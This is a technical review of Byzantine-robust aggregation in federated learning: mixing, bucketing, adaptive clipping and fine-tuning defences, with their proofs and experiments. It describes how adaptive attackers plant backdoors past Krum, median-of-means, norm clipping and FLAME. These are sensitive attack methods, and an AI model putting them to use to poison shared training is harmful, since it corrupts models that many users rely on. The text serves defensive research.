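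A small κ matters because it limits how badly training can go. The theorem that shows this is about a simpler procedure than federated averaging. Each honest client sends the gradient of its loss, which is the vector of slopes that shows how the loss on its data changes with each parameter. The server combines the gradients with *F* and takes a step in the opposite direction. Honest gradients may differ from client to client, but their variance never exceeds some number $G^2$, which measures how heterogeneous the data is. After *T* steps, the server keeps the model $\hat{\theta}$ at which the combined gradient was shortest, and Allouah and colleagues prove that

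$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat{\theta})\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss and *L* limits how quickly the gradients can change. A gradient of zero means no small change to the model would reduce the honest clients' loss. The last term shrinks to zero during training, but $4\kappa G^2$ stays. If all clients have the same data, *G* is zero, so $4\kappa G^2$ is zero for any finite κ. With heterogeneous data, κ determines how much of the disagreement between honest clients an attacker can exploit.

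No rule can get κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). Suppose *n* − *f* clients send 0 and *f* clients send 1. If the honest clients are those sending 0, their variance is zero, so the rule must output 0. But the honest group could also consist of all *f* clients sending 1 and *n* − 2*f* of those sending 0. Its mean is then *f*/(*n* − *f*), while the rule still outputs 0 because its inputs are the same. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). For 20 clients with four malicious, this is one third.

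The common rules don't reach this limit, at least not in the proofs. The coefficients that Allouah and colleagues establish are

$$\kappa_{\text{trimmed mean}} = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right), \qquad \kappa_{\text{median}} = 4\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2, \qquad \kappa_{\text{Krum}} = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

where the middle one applies to both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median, and the last to a slightly modified Krum. The trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero as malicious clients become rarer. The others never fall below 4 or 6.

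The rules themselves have this weakness, not just the proofs. Suppose ten honest clients send −1, ten other honest clients send +1, and one malicious client also sends +1. The honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1, but both medians and Krum output +1, so κ is at least 1 for these rules even though only one client in 21 is malicious. When honest clients are evenly split between two values, a rule that picks a typical update outputs one of them, and a single malicious client can determine which.

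### Nearest neighbour mixing

The remedy in *Fixing by Mixing* is a pre-aggregation step called nearest neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, counting the update itself. It then applies a robust aggregation rule to the *n* averages.

In the example with 21 clients, each average covers 20 updates. An update of +1 becomes the average of eleven +1s and nine −1s, which is 0.1. An update of −1 becomes the average of ten of each, which is 0. The median of the mixed updates is 0.1 instead of 1, so the malicious client's influence is ten times smaller.

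The theorem about the combination is short. If *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust, then mixing followed by *F* is (*f*, κ′)-robust with

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

To see why, take one honest client. Its *n* − *f* nearest neighbours and the *n* − *f* honest updates can differ in at most *f* members. Any malicious updates among the neighbours must be fairly close to the client's own update, or honest ones would have taken their places. Replacing up to *f* honest updates in the group therefore can't move its average far from the honest mean. Averaged over all honest clients, the squared distance between a mixed update and the honest mean is at most 8*f*/(*n* − *f*) times the original variance. The factor κ + 1 covers both the robust rule's error on the mixed updates and any shift in their mean caused by the mixing.

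For a fixed κ, κ′ shrinks in proportion to *f*/*n*, so Allouah and colleagues call the combination optimal. But with 20 clients, four of them malicious, 8*f*/(*n* − *f*) is 2, so mixing raises κ to 2(κ + 1). The table gives the proved coefficients for 20 clients, where smaller is better.

| Rule | *f* = 1, alone | *f* = 1, mixed first | *f* = 4, alone | *f* = 4, mixed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
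| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 7.33 |
| Either median | 4.46 | 2.30 | 7.11 | 16.22 |
| Krum | 6.33 | 3.09 | 8.00 | 18.00 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Mixing more than doubles the proved coefficient at *f* = 4. It helps Krum and the medians at *f* = 1, but at *f* = 2 their coefficients are already slightly worse with it than without. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, give the general condition, which is that mixing improves the bound only if

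$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{\kappa}{8 + 9\kappa}$$

The right side is below one ninth for every κ. The condition never holds for the trimmed mean. As *f* shrinks, the trimmed mean's coefficient approaches 6*f*/*n* without mixing and 8*f*/*n* with it.

When a fifth of the clients are malicious, the bound is worse with mixing, so the theorem gives no reason to add it and any reason has to come from experiments. The actual result may not be worse, because both numbers are upper limits and the true errors could be anywhere below them.

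Mixing also doesn't guarantee that unusual honest clients influence the result. If the malicious client in the toy round sends 0.9 instead of −14, mixing replaces each of the updates 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 with 1.05, the average of those three and the malicious 0.9. The median is then 1.05, and the honest client that sent 0.7 has contributed nothing to it.

### Bucketing, and how the two compare in tests

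*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an older pre-aggregation step. The server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of *s*, averages each group and passes the averages to a robust rule. The paper introduced this step because robust rules can fail even without an attacker. When 20 honest clients held very uneven amounts of each handwritten digit, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but Krum reached 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%, because they kept ignoring the clients with rare digits.

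The paper also introduces an attack that exploits this weakness, in which every malicious client copies the same honest client. No filter can tell the copies from the original, but they give that client's data too much weight. With five of 25 clients malicious and heterogeneous data, plain averaging still reached 92.7%, while the median fell to 64.3% and Krum to 37.3%.

Averaging in groups of *s* divides the expected variance between honest inputs by *s*, but it can also multiply the malicious share by *s*, since one malicious member can move its group's average anywhere. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this trade-off and choose *s* so that the aggregation rule can still tolerate the larger share.

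Variance falls only on average over random shuffles. If a shuffle puts similar updates together, the group averages are as far apart as the updates were. The malicious share, however, often rises. If a server randomly pairs 20 clients, four of them malicious, those four land in different pairs in 69% of shuffles. Four of the ten inputs are then malicious, or 40% instead of 20%. This raises the median's proved coefficient from 7.11 to 36, while the variance only halves on average.

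With five malicious clients, there is a 52% chance that all five land in different pairs. Half of the median's inputs are then malicious, and the median has no guarantee. This is why groups of two can lower a rule's breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25, as Wang and colleagues point out. Their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, fit this. With 20 clients, rules combined with bucketing failed once more than four clients were malicious, while the same rules without bucketing coped with at least six.

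Mixing avoids both problems because it involves no randomness and passes on as many updates as it received, so the malicious share stays the same. It requires more computation, because the server has to calculate the distance between every pair of updates, but Krum requires that too.

Allouah and colleagues compared the two steps on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. They ran five attacks, including the small coordinated shifts of Baruch's group and the copying attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks, in per cent. Averaging reached 98.0% without any attack.

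| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Mixing gave the best worst case for every rule by a wide margin, though it wasn't the best choice against every attack. Under the small shifts, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and only 81.3% with mixing. The worst case is still the fairer measure, because the server's operator doesn't know which attack is coming.

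The accuracies somewhat overstate how well all the methods would perform in practice, because each is the highest value the model reached at any point in training, and a server with no clean test data would not know when to stop.

With four malicious clients out of 17, mixing worsens the trimmed mean's proved coefficient from 3.9 to 11.9, yet in these experiments it raised the worst-case accuracy by more than 50 points. Allouah and colleagues note that the proof doesn't explain this improvement and suspect that an average-case analysis would. In tests by Wang and colleagues with moderately uneven data, mixing also kept accuracy high with nine malicious clients out of 20, far above the one-ninth limit for improving the bound. With 30% malicious clients and very uneven data, it stopped helping, presumably because a client's nearest neighbours then include more malicious updates.

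### Why a fixed clipping bound voids the guarantee

Many of the experiments behind these methods also clipped long gradients before aggregating them, usually with a fixed bound and little comment. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows that this destroys the robustness guarantee. Clipping with any fixed bound *C*, followed by any robust rule, is not (*f*, κ)-robust for any κ, however large.

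One example proves this. Suppose all the honest clients send the same update, with length 2*C*. Their variance is zero, so the definition allows an error of κ times zero, and the output must equal that update. But clipping halves every honest update before the rule is applied. The rule then correctly returns the halved update, which is wrong by a distance of *C*, so the combination does not meet the definition for any κ.

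The error in this example does little harm. The output points in the right direction but is too short, so the model would learn more slowly but not wrongly. Real harm arises when honest updates differ in length. Suppose ten clients send +1 and one sends −10, because its data is unusual and the model does badly on it. The mean is zero. With a bound of 1, the last client's update becomes −1 and the mean becomes 0.82, so the model moves away from what the unusual client needs, and may keep doing so.

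In experiments, a fixed bound has helped or hurt depending on the attack. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with ten honest clients and three malicious ones, using mixing and a trimmed mean, and sorted the images by label so that the honest clients had almost no digits in common. A fixed bound of 2 worked well when the malicious clients reversed the direction of their updates, but failed completely when they trained on wrongly labelled images. In FLAME's tests on network traffic, too, no single fixed bound was safe.

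### Adaptive robust clipping

The 2024 paper therefore proposes a bound that depends on the updates. In adaptive robust clipping, or ARC, the server sorts the updates by length and computes

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f}{n}(n-f) \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. It then shrinks the *k* longest updates to the length of the next longest, and leaves the rest alone. With 20 clients and four malicious, *k* is 6, so the server clips the six longest updates to the length of the seventh.

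Since this choice of *k* is never smaller than *f*, the *k* + 1 longest updates always include an honest one, so the attacker can't push the bound above the length of the longest honest update. Since *k* is also never too large, some honest updates always stay unclipped (at least ten of the 16 here). A fixed bound can't guarantee that any honest update stays unclipped, and the counterexample depended on clipping all of them.

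Allouah and colleagues prove that if *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust, then ARC followed by *F* is (*f*, κ + 2*f*/(*n* − 2*f*))-robust. Because κ is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), the new coefficient is at most 3κ. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, ARC adds 0.67, so the trimmed mean's coefficient rises from 2.67 to 3.33. If mixing is applied between ARC and the trimmed mean, the coefficient rises from 7.33 to 8.00.

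The key step in the proof also applies to other clipping bounds. Clipping adds to κ at most the number of clipped honest updates divided by the number of unclipped honest updates. FLAME's bound, the median length of all the updates, clips at most half of them, so some honest updates always remain unclipped. A robust rule applied after this clipping would still have a guarantee, with at most *n*/(*n* − 2*f*) added to κ, or 1.67 in this case. ARC's advantage is that it clips less when fewer attackers are expected, and not at all when none are.

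So ARC makes the proved coefficient slightly worse, as mixing often does, but the practical gains are again large. The comparisons below all use mixing, with and without ARC, and each figure is the best accuracy reached during training under the most damaging of five attacks.

On MNIST with the images sorted by label, ten honest clients and one malicious client, the combination that the earlier paper had proved optimal, mixing followed by a trimmed mean or a geometric median, reached only about 15% accuracy, little better than guessing. With ARC applied first, both versions exceeded 85% with one or two malicious clients. With three, the trimmed mean still reached nearly 70%. On less extreme data, ARC made little difference until there were many attackers. With seven malicious clients out of 17, accuracy was below 40% without ARC and above 80% with it.

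On CIFAR-10, one malicious client out of 17 was enough to do serious damage when the data was very uneven:

| Rule, after mixing | Without ARC | With ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Averaging with no attacker reached 70%, so ARC recovered most of the loss. With ARC, the four rules also performed almost equally, which suggests that in this setting the choice of rule matters less than what the server does before applying it.

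Clipping helps a lot even though it makes the bound worse, and Allouah and colleagues attribute this to the model's starting point. With ARC, the combined gradient can never be longer than the longest honest one. Other robust rules don't guarantee this. For example, if two honest clients send (0, 1) and (1, 0), each of length 1, and a malicious client sends (1, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which is longer than either honest gradient. If a model starts in a good place, where honest gradients are short, then with ARC an attacker can't move it far in one step. The usual lower bounds on error allow for any starting point, however bad.

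To test this, they multiplied the starting parameters by factors of up to five. ARC's advantage shrank as the starting point got worse and disappeared at a factor of five. But training failed at that factor even without an attacker, so in practice nobody would start from such a model.

They also prove that ARC can beat the general lower limit if the honest gradients are bounded at the start. This theorem uses a looser measure of heterogeneity, in which the variance of honest gradients can be as large as $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H\|^2$, so clients may disagree more while the model is still bad. On this measure, no method can give a guarantee for every starting point once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + *B*²), or one third if *B* = 1. With the bounded start, ARC keeps some guarantee up to a malicious share of one half.

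However, the theorem proves an improvement over the lower limit only for malicious shares extremely close to that threshold. Its constant is at least 640, so the share must be within about 0.16% of the threshold's value. In an experiment with 11 clients, each additional attacker changes the share by about nine percentage points, so the share would fall within that range only by coincidence. The theorem supports the explanation in principle, but it can't account for a gain of 70 points.

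Allouah and colleagues conclude that adding ARC has no downside. This fits their experiments, where ARC did at least as well as no clipping, but adding it weakens the guarantee by a factor of up to three.

### Robust mixing in general

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, generalised nearest neighbour mixing to a family of pre-aggregation steps. They call a step an (*f*, δ)-robust mixing if putting it before any (*f*, κ)-robust rule gives a combination with coefficient δ(1 + κ). Nearest neighbour mixing meets this definition with δ = 8*f*/(*n* − *f*).

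The definition makes stages interchangeable. A designer who has proved δ for a mixing step can pair it with any rule whose κ is known and obtain the result for the combination without a new proof.

To build such steps, Gaucher and colleagues borrow from gossip algorithms, in which clients exchange updates with one another without a server. The server imitates one round of gossip. For each update $x_i$, it computes the differences $x_i - x_j$ to all the updates, adds them up with a method that limits the influence of *f* bad ones, divides by *n* − *f* and subtracts the result from $x_i$. If the method leaves out the *f* largest differences, this is nearest neighbour mixing. A more accurate method gives a smaller δ, and the best one they list achieves 4*f*/(*n* − *f*), half the earlier value.

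For 20 clients and four malicious, this makes δ exactly 1, so the new coefficient is κ + 1. The trimmed mean goes from 2.67 to 3.67 instead of 7.33, and Krum from 8 to 9 instead of 18. Mixing still doesn't improve the bound, but it no longer doubles it. An improvement now requires a malicious share below one fifth, where it used to require one below one ninth. (The paper's tables print larger coefficients for the trimmed mean and Krum than the 2023 proofs establish, apparently through a copying error, and these figures use the 2023 ones.)

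The same paper analyses a single rule that weakens the case for stacking, at least in theory. The rule is based on the Huber estimator, a classical compromise between the mean and the median. The server starts with a guess at the mean, clips each update's distance from the guess, moves the guess to the clipped average and repeats, recalculating the clipping threshold from the distances each time. After enough repetitions, the coefficient approaches 2*f*/(*n* − 3*f*), provided that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. For 20 clients, four of them malicious, that is 1.0, lower than the coefficient for any combination above. Gaucher and colleagues believe this is the smallest coefficient anyone has proved, and show that the rule also beats the best one they can derive from mixing.

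κ is a poor guide to how rules behave, so this rule's κ is not reason enough to run it alone instead of a stack. Wang and colleagues prove the same coefficient for another version of the Huber rule and for a rule of their own, which ignores distant updates, whereas the Huber rule clips them. In their MNIST tests with five malicious clients out of 20, a bit-flipping attack reduced the Huber rule to 9.8% accuracy, the level of guessing, while their own rule reached 95.8%. The coefficients are equal only if the server sets the clipping threshold from the mean and variance of the honest updates, which it doesn't know. For their own rule, Wang and colleagues estimate these with medians, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

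In this literature, "optimal" means that the error depends on *f*, *n* and *G* in the best possible way, ignoring constant factors. With 20 clients, four malicious and *B* = 0, the lower limit that Gaucher and colleagues cite for the squared gradient is about 0.083*G*². *Fixing by Mixing* gives a bound of about 10.7*G*² for the trimmed mean, which counts as optimal even though this bound is 128 times as large as the lower limit. With a gap this large, worst-case theory can identify methods that fail outright, as it does for fixed clipping, but it can't reliably rank the others.

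### What a bounded error still allows

These guarantees depend on *f*, which the server has to guess. If the guess is too high, the rules Wang and colleagues analyse remain robust but with a larger κ. The guarantees no longer hold if the guess is too low, or in any round where random sampling draws more than *f* malicious clients. The convergence theorems also assume that every client takes part in every step and sends a gradient, or a running average of its gradients, and federated averaging meets neither condition.

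The bigger omission is backdoors. Karimireddy and colleagues say they are concerned with the model's overall accuracy and call backdoors an open problem. The experiments with mixing and ARC also measured only accuracy. The definition of (*f*, κ)-robustness limits how far the output can be from the honest mean, but not the direction of the error, and a backdoor may need only a small error in the right direction.

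In the handwriting experiment by Sun and colleagues, one attacker among 30 clients planted a backdoor by moving the global model about 0.17, while most honest updates had a length of up to 2. If those honest updates typically lay a distance of 1 from their mean, which is plausible, the lower limit on κ means that no rule could guarantee an error below √(1/28), or about 0.19. The trimmed mean's proved limit would be about 0.47. The backdoor's shift is smaller than both, so (*f*, κ)-robustness can't rule out the attack getting past a trimmed mean, though this doesn't prove that it would.

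Training for longer doesn't close the gap. The convergence theorem guarantees that the honest clients' loss will be nearly flat around the final model. But honest clients rarely have examples of the attacker's chosen inputs, so their loss hardly changes when the model learns the wrong outputs for them. A model with a working backdoor can therefore satisfy the theorem. The attacker can also push the model a little in the same direction every round, and if that direction doesn't affect the honest clients' loss, their gradients won't counteract it.

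The noise that FLAME relies on to remove subtle backdoors counts as a defect by this standard. If all honest updates are identical, their variance is zero, so a robust combination must return them exactly. Noise added at the end makes the output wrong, and no value of κ is large enough to allow for it, just as with a fixed clipping bound. Proving that a combination with added noise is robust would require a different definition, one that tolerates a small error even when the honest clients agree.

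## The view that stages must have opposite weaknesses

A proven limit on the aggregate's error does not rule out a backdoor that needs only a small shift. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues accept that no filter or robust aggregation rule will stop every small shift, and look for a later stage that removes whatever gets through. They argue that a stack is safe only if its stages fail against different attacks, so that each stage can handle the updates the other misses. FLAME's designers hoped noise would do something similar. Fenaux's group uses fine-tuning on clean data instead, and states a condition under which two stages should be enough. The paper first appeared in 2025, and a 2026 revision tests more defences.

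### Two thresholds and the gap between them

The argument rests on one number, the deviation δ, which is the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. With *n* clients, *m* of them malicious,

$$\delta = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} T(w, d_i)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} T(w, d_i \cup b_i)\right] \right\|$$

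Here $T(w, d)$ is the update from training the global model *w* on data *d*, $d_i$ is a client's clean data, and $b_i$ is the set of backdoor examples that a malicious client adds. 𝔼 is the expected value.

Filters and robust aggregation rules (the anvil) work best when δ is large, because an update far from the honest majority is easy to spot. Fenaux and colleagues infer that each such defence has a threshold $\delta_1$ above which it stops every backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data (the hammer) works best when δ is small. A little training can undo a small change, but undoing a large one takes so much training that the model also loses what it learned from the clients. So fine-tuning has a threshold $\delta_2$ below which it removes every backdoor. An attacker facing both can succeed only if

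$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

Suppose a filter stops every deviation above 3 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below 2.

| Deviation | Filter | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lets it through | removes it | no backdoor |
| 2.5 | may let it through | may not remove it | backdoor may survive |
| 4 | stops it | has nothing to remove | no backdoor |

The attacker's opportunity is the gap between 2 and 3. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that the right pair of stages would have $\delta_1 \le \delta_2$, which would leave no gap. They argue that two filters can't achieve this because both let small deviations through.

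Even if thresholds exist, the server's operator still has to find them. The operator can also raise $\delta_2$ as far as they like by fine-tuning until the model has forgotten everything, so the conjecture is interesting only for a model that stays accurate, as Fenaux's group recognises.

For norm clipping, $\delta_1$ may not exist. An update of length 1,000 that the server clips to 5 does the same harm as one that arrives with length 5, so a backdoor that works at the clipping bound also works at every length above it. The defence therefore depends on whether fine-tuning can remove the largest deviation that clipping lets through.

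The timing also doesn't match, because δ describes a single round, but in the experiments fine-tuning happens once, after training. If an attacker pushes the model slightly in the same direction for many rounds, fine-tuning has to undo the accumulated shift.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model forget

The removal step comes from work on centrally trained models. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that high learning rates remove a backdoor, while low ones preserve the model's accuracy. Their method, super-fine-tuning, cycles the learning rate between a low base and a high maximum, and lowers the maximum after about ten passes through the data. For a CIFAR-10 backdoor whose trigger was blended faintly into the image, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 8.2%, with accuracy at 93.7%.

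*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data brings a poisoned model as close as desired to the one that the clean data alone would produce, and that high learning rates early on speed this up. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex. A federated server that fine-tuned its model this far on its own clean data would remove the backdoor, but also everything else the model had learned from the clients.

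When Fenaux and colleagues tried super-fine-tuning on federated models, the high learning rates destroyed the model's accuracy without removing the backdoor. Their remedy, clipped super-fine-tuning, caps the length of each gradient during fine-tuning, which is separate from clipping the clients' updates. With 2,000 clean images, caps of 5 and 10 removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client out of 20, with little loss of accuracy. Against eight malicious clients, no cap they tried was enough.

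The fine-tuning has to come last, because a backdoor returns quickly if training continues on poisoned data. After Sha and colleagues cut a backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, two passes over data containing 10% poisoned examples brought it back to 93.5%. A model that had never had the backdoor needed seven passes to learn it about as well. In a federated system that keeps training, the malicious clients would supply the poisoned examples. Because only the final model is fine-tuned, clients also work with a backdoored model throughout training.

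### An attacker that sees every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues test defences against an attacker that knows the algorithm and its settings, and sees all the honest updates in each round before sending its own. Real clients can't normally see one another's updates, but the assumption follows the cryptographic practice of designing for a very powerful opponent so that weaker ones pose no threat.

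Their attacks exploit whatever a defence still permits. Against norm clipping, the attacker submits updates with the largest norm the bound allows. With eight malicious clients out of 20, the backdoor succeeded at every bound they tried. Stricter bounds only delayed it and reduced accuracy by up to 20 points.

To beat Krum, the attacker moves its update towards the honest average until Krum selects it. On CIFAR-10, a single malicious client got its update selected in every round. Accuracy on the main task improved, because the malicious update contained information from all the honest clients, whereas Krum normally uses only one client's update. A server that judged its defence by accuracy would therefore have missed the attack.

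Median-of-means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages, much like bucketing followed by a median. An extreme malicious update drags its group's average far to one side, which moves the median to a neighbouring value on that side. The shift is small for each parameter but large across all of them, as in the attack by Baruch's group. One malicious client couldn't shift the median far enough to plant a backdoor, but two reached 100% attack success with no loss of accuracy.

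FLAME is harder to get past, but an attacker that sees the honest updates can predict which directions will fall into the majority cluster and roughly what the median length will be. Two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to beat it, whereas blended updates had failed in tests by FLAME's designers. Those tests used an easier task, but their attackers also couldn't see the honest updates, which suggests that FLAME's strength depends partly on keeping those updates hidden from attackers.

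### Which pairings held

In the 2026 revision, Fenaux and colleagues tested defences both alone and followed by clipped super-fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. They allowed up to eight malicious clients, the most that Krum's guarantee permits for 20. They counted a defence as failed when attack success reached 50%. Of the defences tested alone, Multi-Metrics, a 2023 filter that combines several distance measures, lasted longest. The figure for median-of-means alone comes from the first version of the paper.

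| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | With clipped super-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | holds against 8 (13.7% attack success) |
| Krum | 1 | holds against 8 (26.9%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | holds against 8 (35.5%) |
| Norm clipping | 1 | fails at 4 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | fails at 2 |

Krum and fine-tuning each failed against a single malicious client when used alone, but together they withstood eight. This is the best evidence that a combination of defences can be much stronger than its parts.

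But every pairing in the table combines a stage meant for large deviations with one meant for small deviations, and two of them failed. The first version included a sixth pairing, in which the server repeats median-of-means ten times with new groups and averages the results. It also failed with two malicious clients, at 94.3%. Half of the six pairings failed, so combining opposite types is not sufficient. Fenaux and colleagues can reply that the failed pairs left a gap between the thresholds, but only running the attack could reveal that gap.

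The two versions also failed differently. In the first, attack success after norm clipping and fine-tuning rose steadily, from 17.3% with one malicious client to 40.3%, 67.9% and 84.0% with two, four and eight. With median-of-means, it jumped from 4.8% to 84.7% when a second malicious client joined. The fine-tuning results with one malicious client offered almost no evidence that the defence would fail with two, because there had been no backdoor to remove.

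FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics can all reject an entire update, which plausibly explains which pairs held. A malicious update has to resemble the honest ones to get past them, and this limits what fine-tuning has left to remove. Norm clipping and median-of-means let every client keep some influence, however odd its update. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a similar divide without any fine-tuning. On the harder of its engine datasets, with four clients, a backdoor succeeded 99.9% of the time with no defence and 92.6% with a trimmed mean or coordinate-wise median, but only 16.1% with Krum. Krum's result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 12.5 points), and four clients are too few for its guarantee to cover even one attacker. The result is also weak evidence of how Krum would perform against an attacker that can see the honest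 updates.

### What counts as holding

At an attack success rate of 35.5%, the backdoor still works on more than one input in three. If attempts were independent, an attacker with three tries would succeed 73% of the time. In runs where no backdoor took hold, ordinary misclassifications produced a measured rate mostly between 2% and 6%. With eight malicious clients, all three successful pairings were well above that range, so fine-tuning had weakened the backdoors without removing them.

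The 50% threshold also makes some differences look larger than they are. FLAME alone counts as broken at 55.6%, while Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning counts as undefeated at 35.5%, although the second test had four times as many malicious clients.

Most of the tests gave all clients similar data. The first version reports results on heterogeneous data only for Krum with fine-tuning, using CIFAR-10 with the classes divided unevenly among clients. The attack's success rate against Krum was between 96.8% and 100% during training, and fine-tuning reduced it to below 50% with one, two, four and eight malicious clients. Final accuracy was between 72.6% and 74.3%. Honest updates vary more in this setting, and the attacker needed a more precise search to find a malicious update that Krum would reliably accept.

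On MNIST, the same pair left attack success between 8.6% and 23.9%, and fine-tuning reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 points. In the revision, the pairings with FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics kept attack success below 50% in every setting.

### Does size decide which stage catches an attack?

The theory makes a prediction that the first version's own data allows one to check. Besides their adaptive attacks, Fenaux and colleagues ran several existing ones, which they sorted by the size of the malicious updates. Model replacement sends large updates, so Krum should stop it and fine-tuning should struggle. Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last, sends small ones, so Krum should miss it and fine-tuning should remove it. These are the attack success rates with the same type of trigger:

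| Attack | Size of updates | Krum alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | large | 100% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Neurotoxin | small | 4.2% | 99.0% | 4.2% |

All four single-stage results are the reverse of the prediction. The 100% figure for Krum needs a caveat, because the attack also reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing. That caveat doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which on its own removed a backdoor planted by large updates but left one planted by small updates almost untouched.

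Size evidently does not decide these cases. Neurotoxin hides its backdoor in parameters that honest training seldom changes, which should protect it from fine-tuning just as a rare trigger word would. That can't be the full explanation, since an ordinary backdoor without this design also survived fine-tuning at 99.3%. The number of rounds in which the attacker reinforces the backdoor may also matter.

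The pair still stopped both attacks, because each stage caught what the other missed. This supports combining stages with opposite weaknesses but casts doubt on δ as the measure of those weaknesses. Without a reliable measure, a designer has to test pairs to find complementary ones.

### Whether the best attack on one stage is the best on both

The adaptive attacks target the filter or aggregation rule, but Fenaux and colleagues argue that they are also the best attacks on the whole stack. The attacker sends the largest deviation that will get past the first stage. Larger deviations are harder to remove, so this also gives the backdoor its best chance of surviving fine-tuning. The revision states this as a proposition.

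That conclusion follows only if the effect of fine-tuning on a backdoor depends solely on the backdoor's size. Two backdoors of the same size can lie in different directions, and fine-tuning will barely change one that depends on parameters the clean data doesn't use. An attacker who knows about the fine-tuning could accept a smaller deviation to use a direction that lasts longer. The results for Neurotoxin and model replacement suggest that this could benefit the attacker.

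The first version doesn't always find the largest deviation either. The main CIFAR-10 experiments attacked Krum with a quick rule of thumb instead of the available exact search, because the rule was good enough to beat Krum. An attack that beats Krum may still leave fine-tuning with an easier task than the strongest attack would. The tests on MNIST and heterogeneous data did use the exact search, and the pair of defences also withstood those attacks.

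Fenaux and colleagues tested one attack aimed at fine-tuning, Forget-Me-Not, which other researchers had designed to survive super-fine-tuning in centrally trained models. With eight malicious clients and no first stage, it reached 95.5% success. Clipped super-fine-tuning cut this to 35.7% and lowered accuracy by about five points. This is reassuring, but it is odd that a plain backdoor under the same conditions survived with 98.7% success. Forget-Me-Not may have transferred badly to federated learning. Testing the proposition would require an attack optimised jointly against Krum and the fine-tuning.

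The comparison with cryptography is limited. A cryptographic proof covers every attack that an opponent with certain powers could mount. The attacker in these experiments is powerful, but the experiments cover only the attacks the researchers thought of.

### The price of clean data

To fine-tune the model, the server needs clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. In the main experiments it has 2,000 images, or 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while each client has 2,400. The server is therefore like a trusted client with slightly less data than the others. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the server could use public data or get data from volunteers.

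Fine-tuning on 2,000 images after Krum lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.1 points in most cases, and left it at around 75%. Undefended models under attack reached 82% to 85%, so most of the loss came from Krum. With 500 images, or 1% of the training set, accuracy after Krum and fine-tuning fell to between 57% and 64%.

Fine-tuning reduces accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. With one malicious client, median-of-means alone kept attack success to 5.7%. Fine-tuning on 500 images then cut accuracy from 84.5% to 33.0%. Since the server can't tell whether there is a backdoor, it can't fine-tune only when necessary.

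Fine-tuning on fewer images removed more backdoors. With norm clipping and eight malicious clients, attack success was 84.0% after fine-tuning on 2,000 images and 19.7% after fine-tuning on 500. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the smaller set and overwrites what it had learned. But they also raised the cap on gradients from 2 to 10 for the smaller set, which let the model change much more at each step and could also explain the result.

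The cap may also have made fine-tuning alone look weaker. In the main comparison with 2,000 images, a cap of 2 left one malicious client's backdoor at 87.5%, although caps of 5 and 10 had removed a single client's backdoor in the earlier trial.

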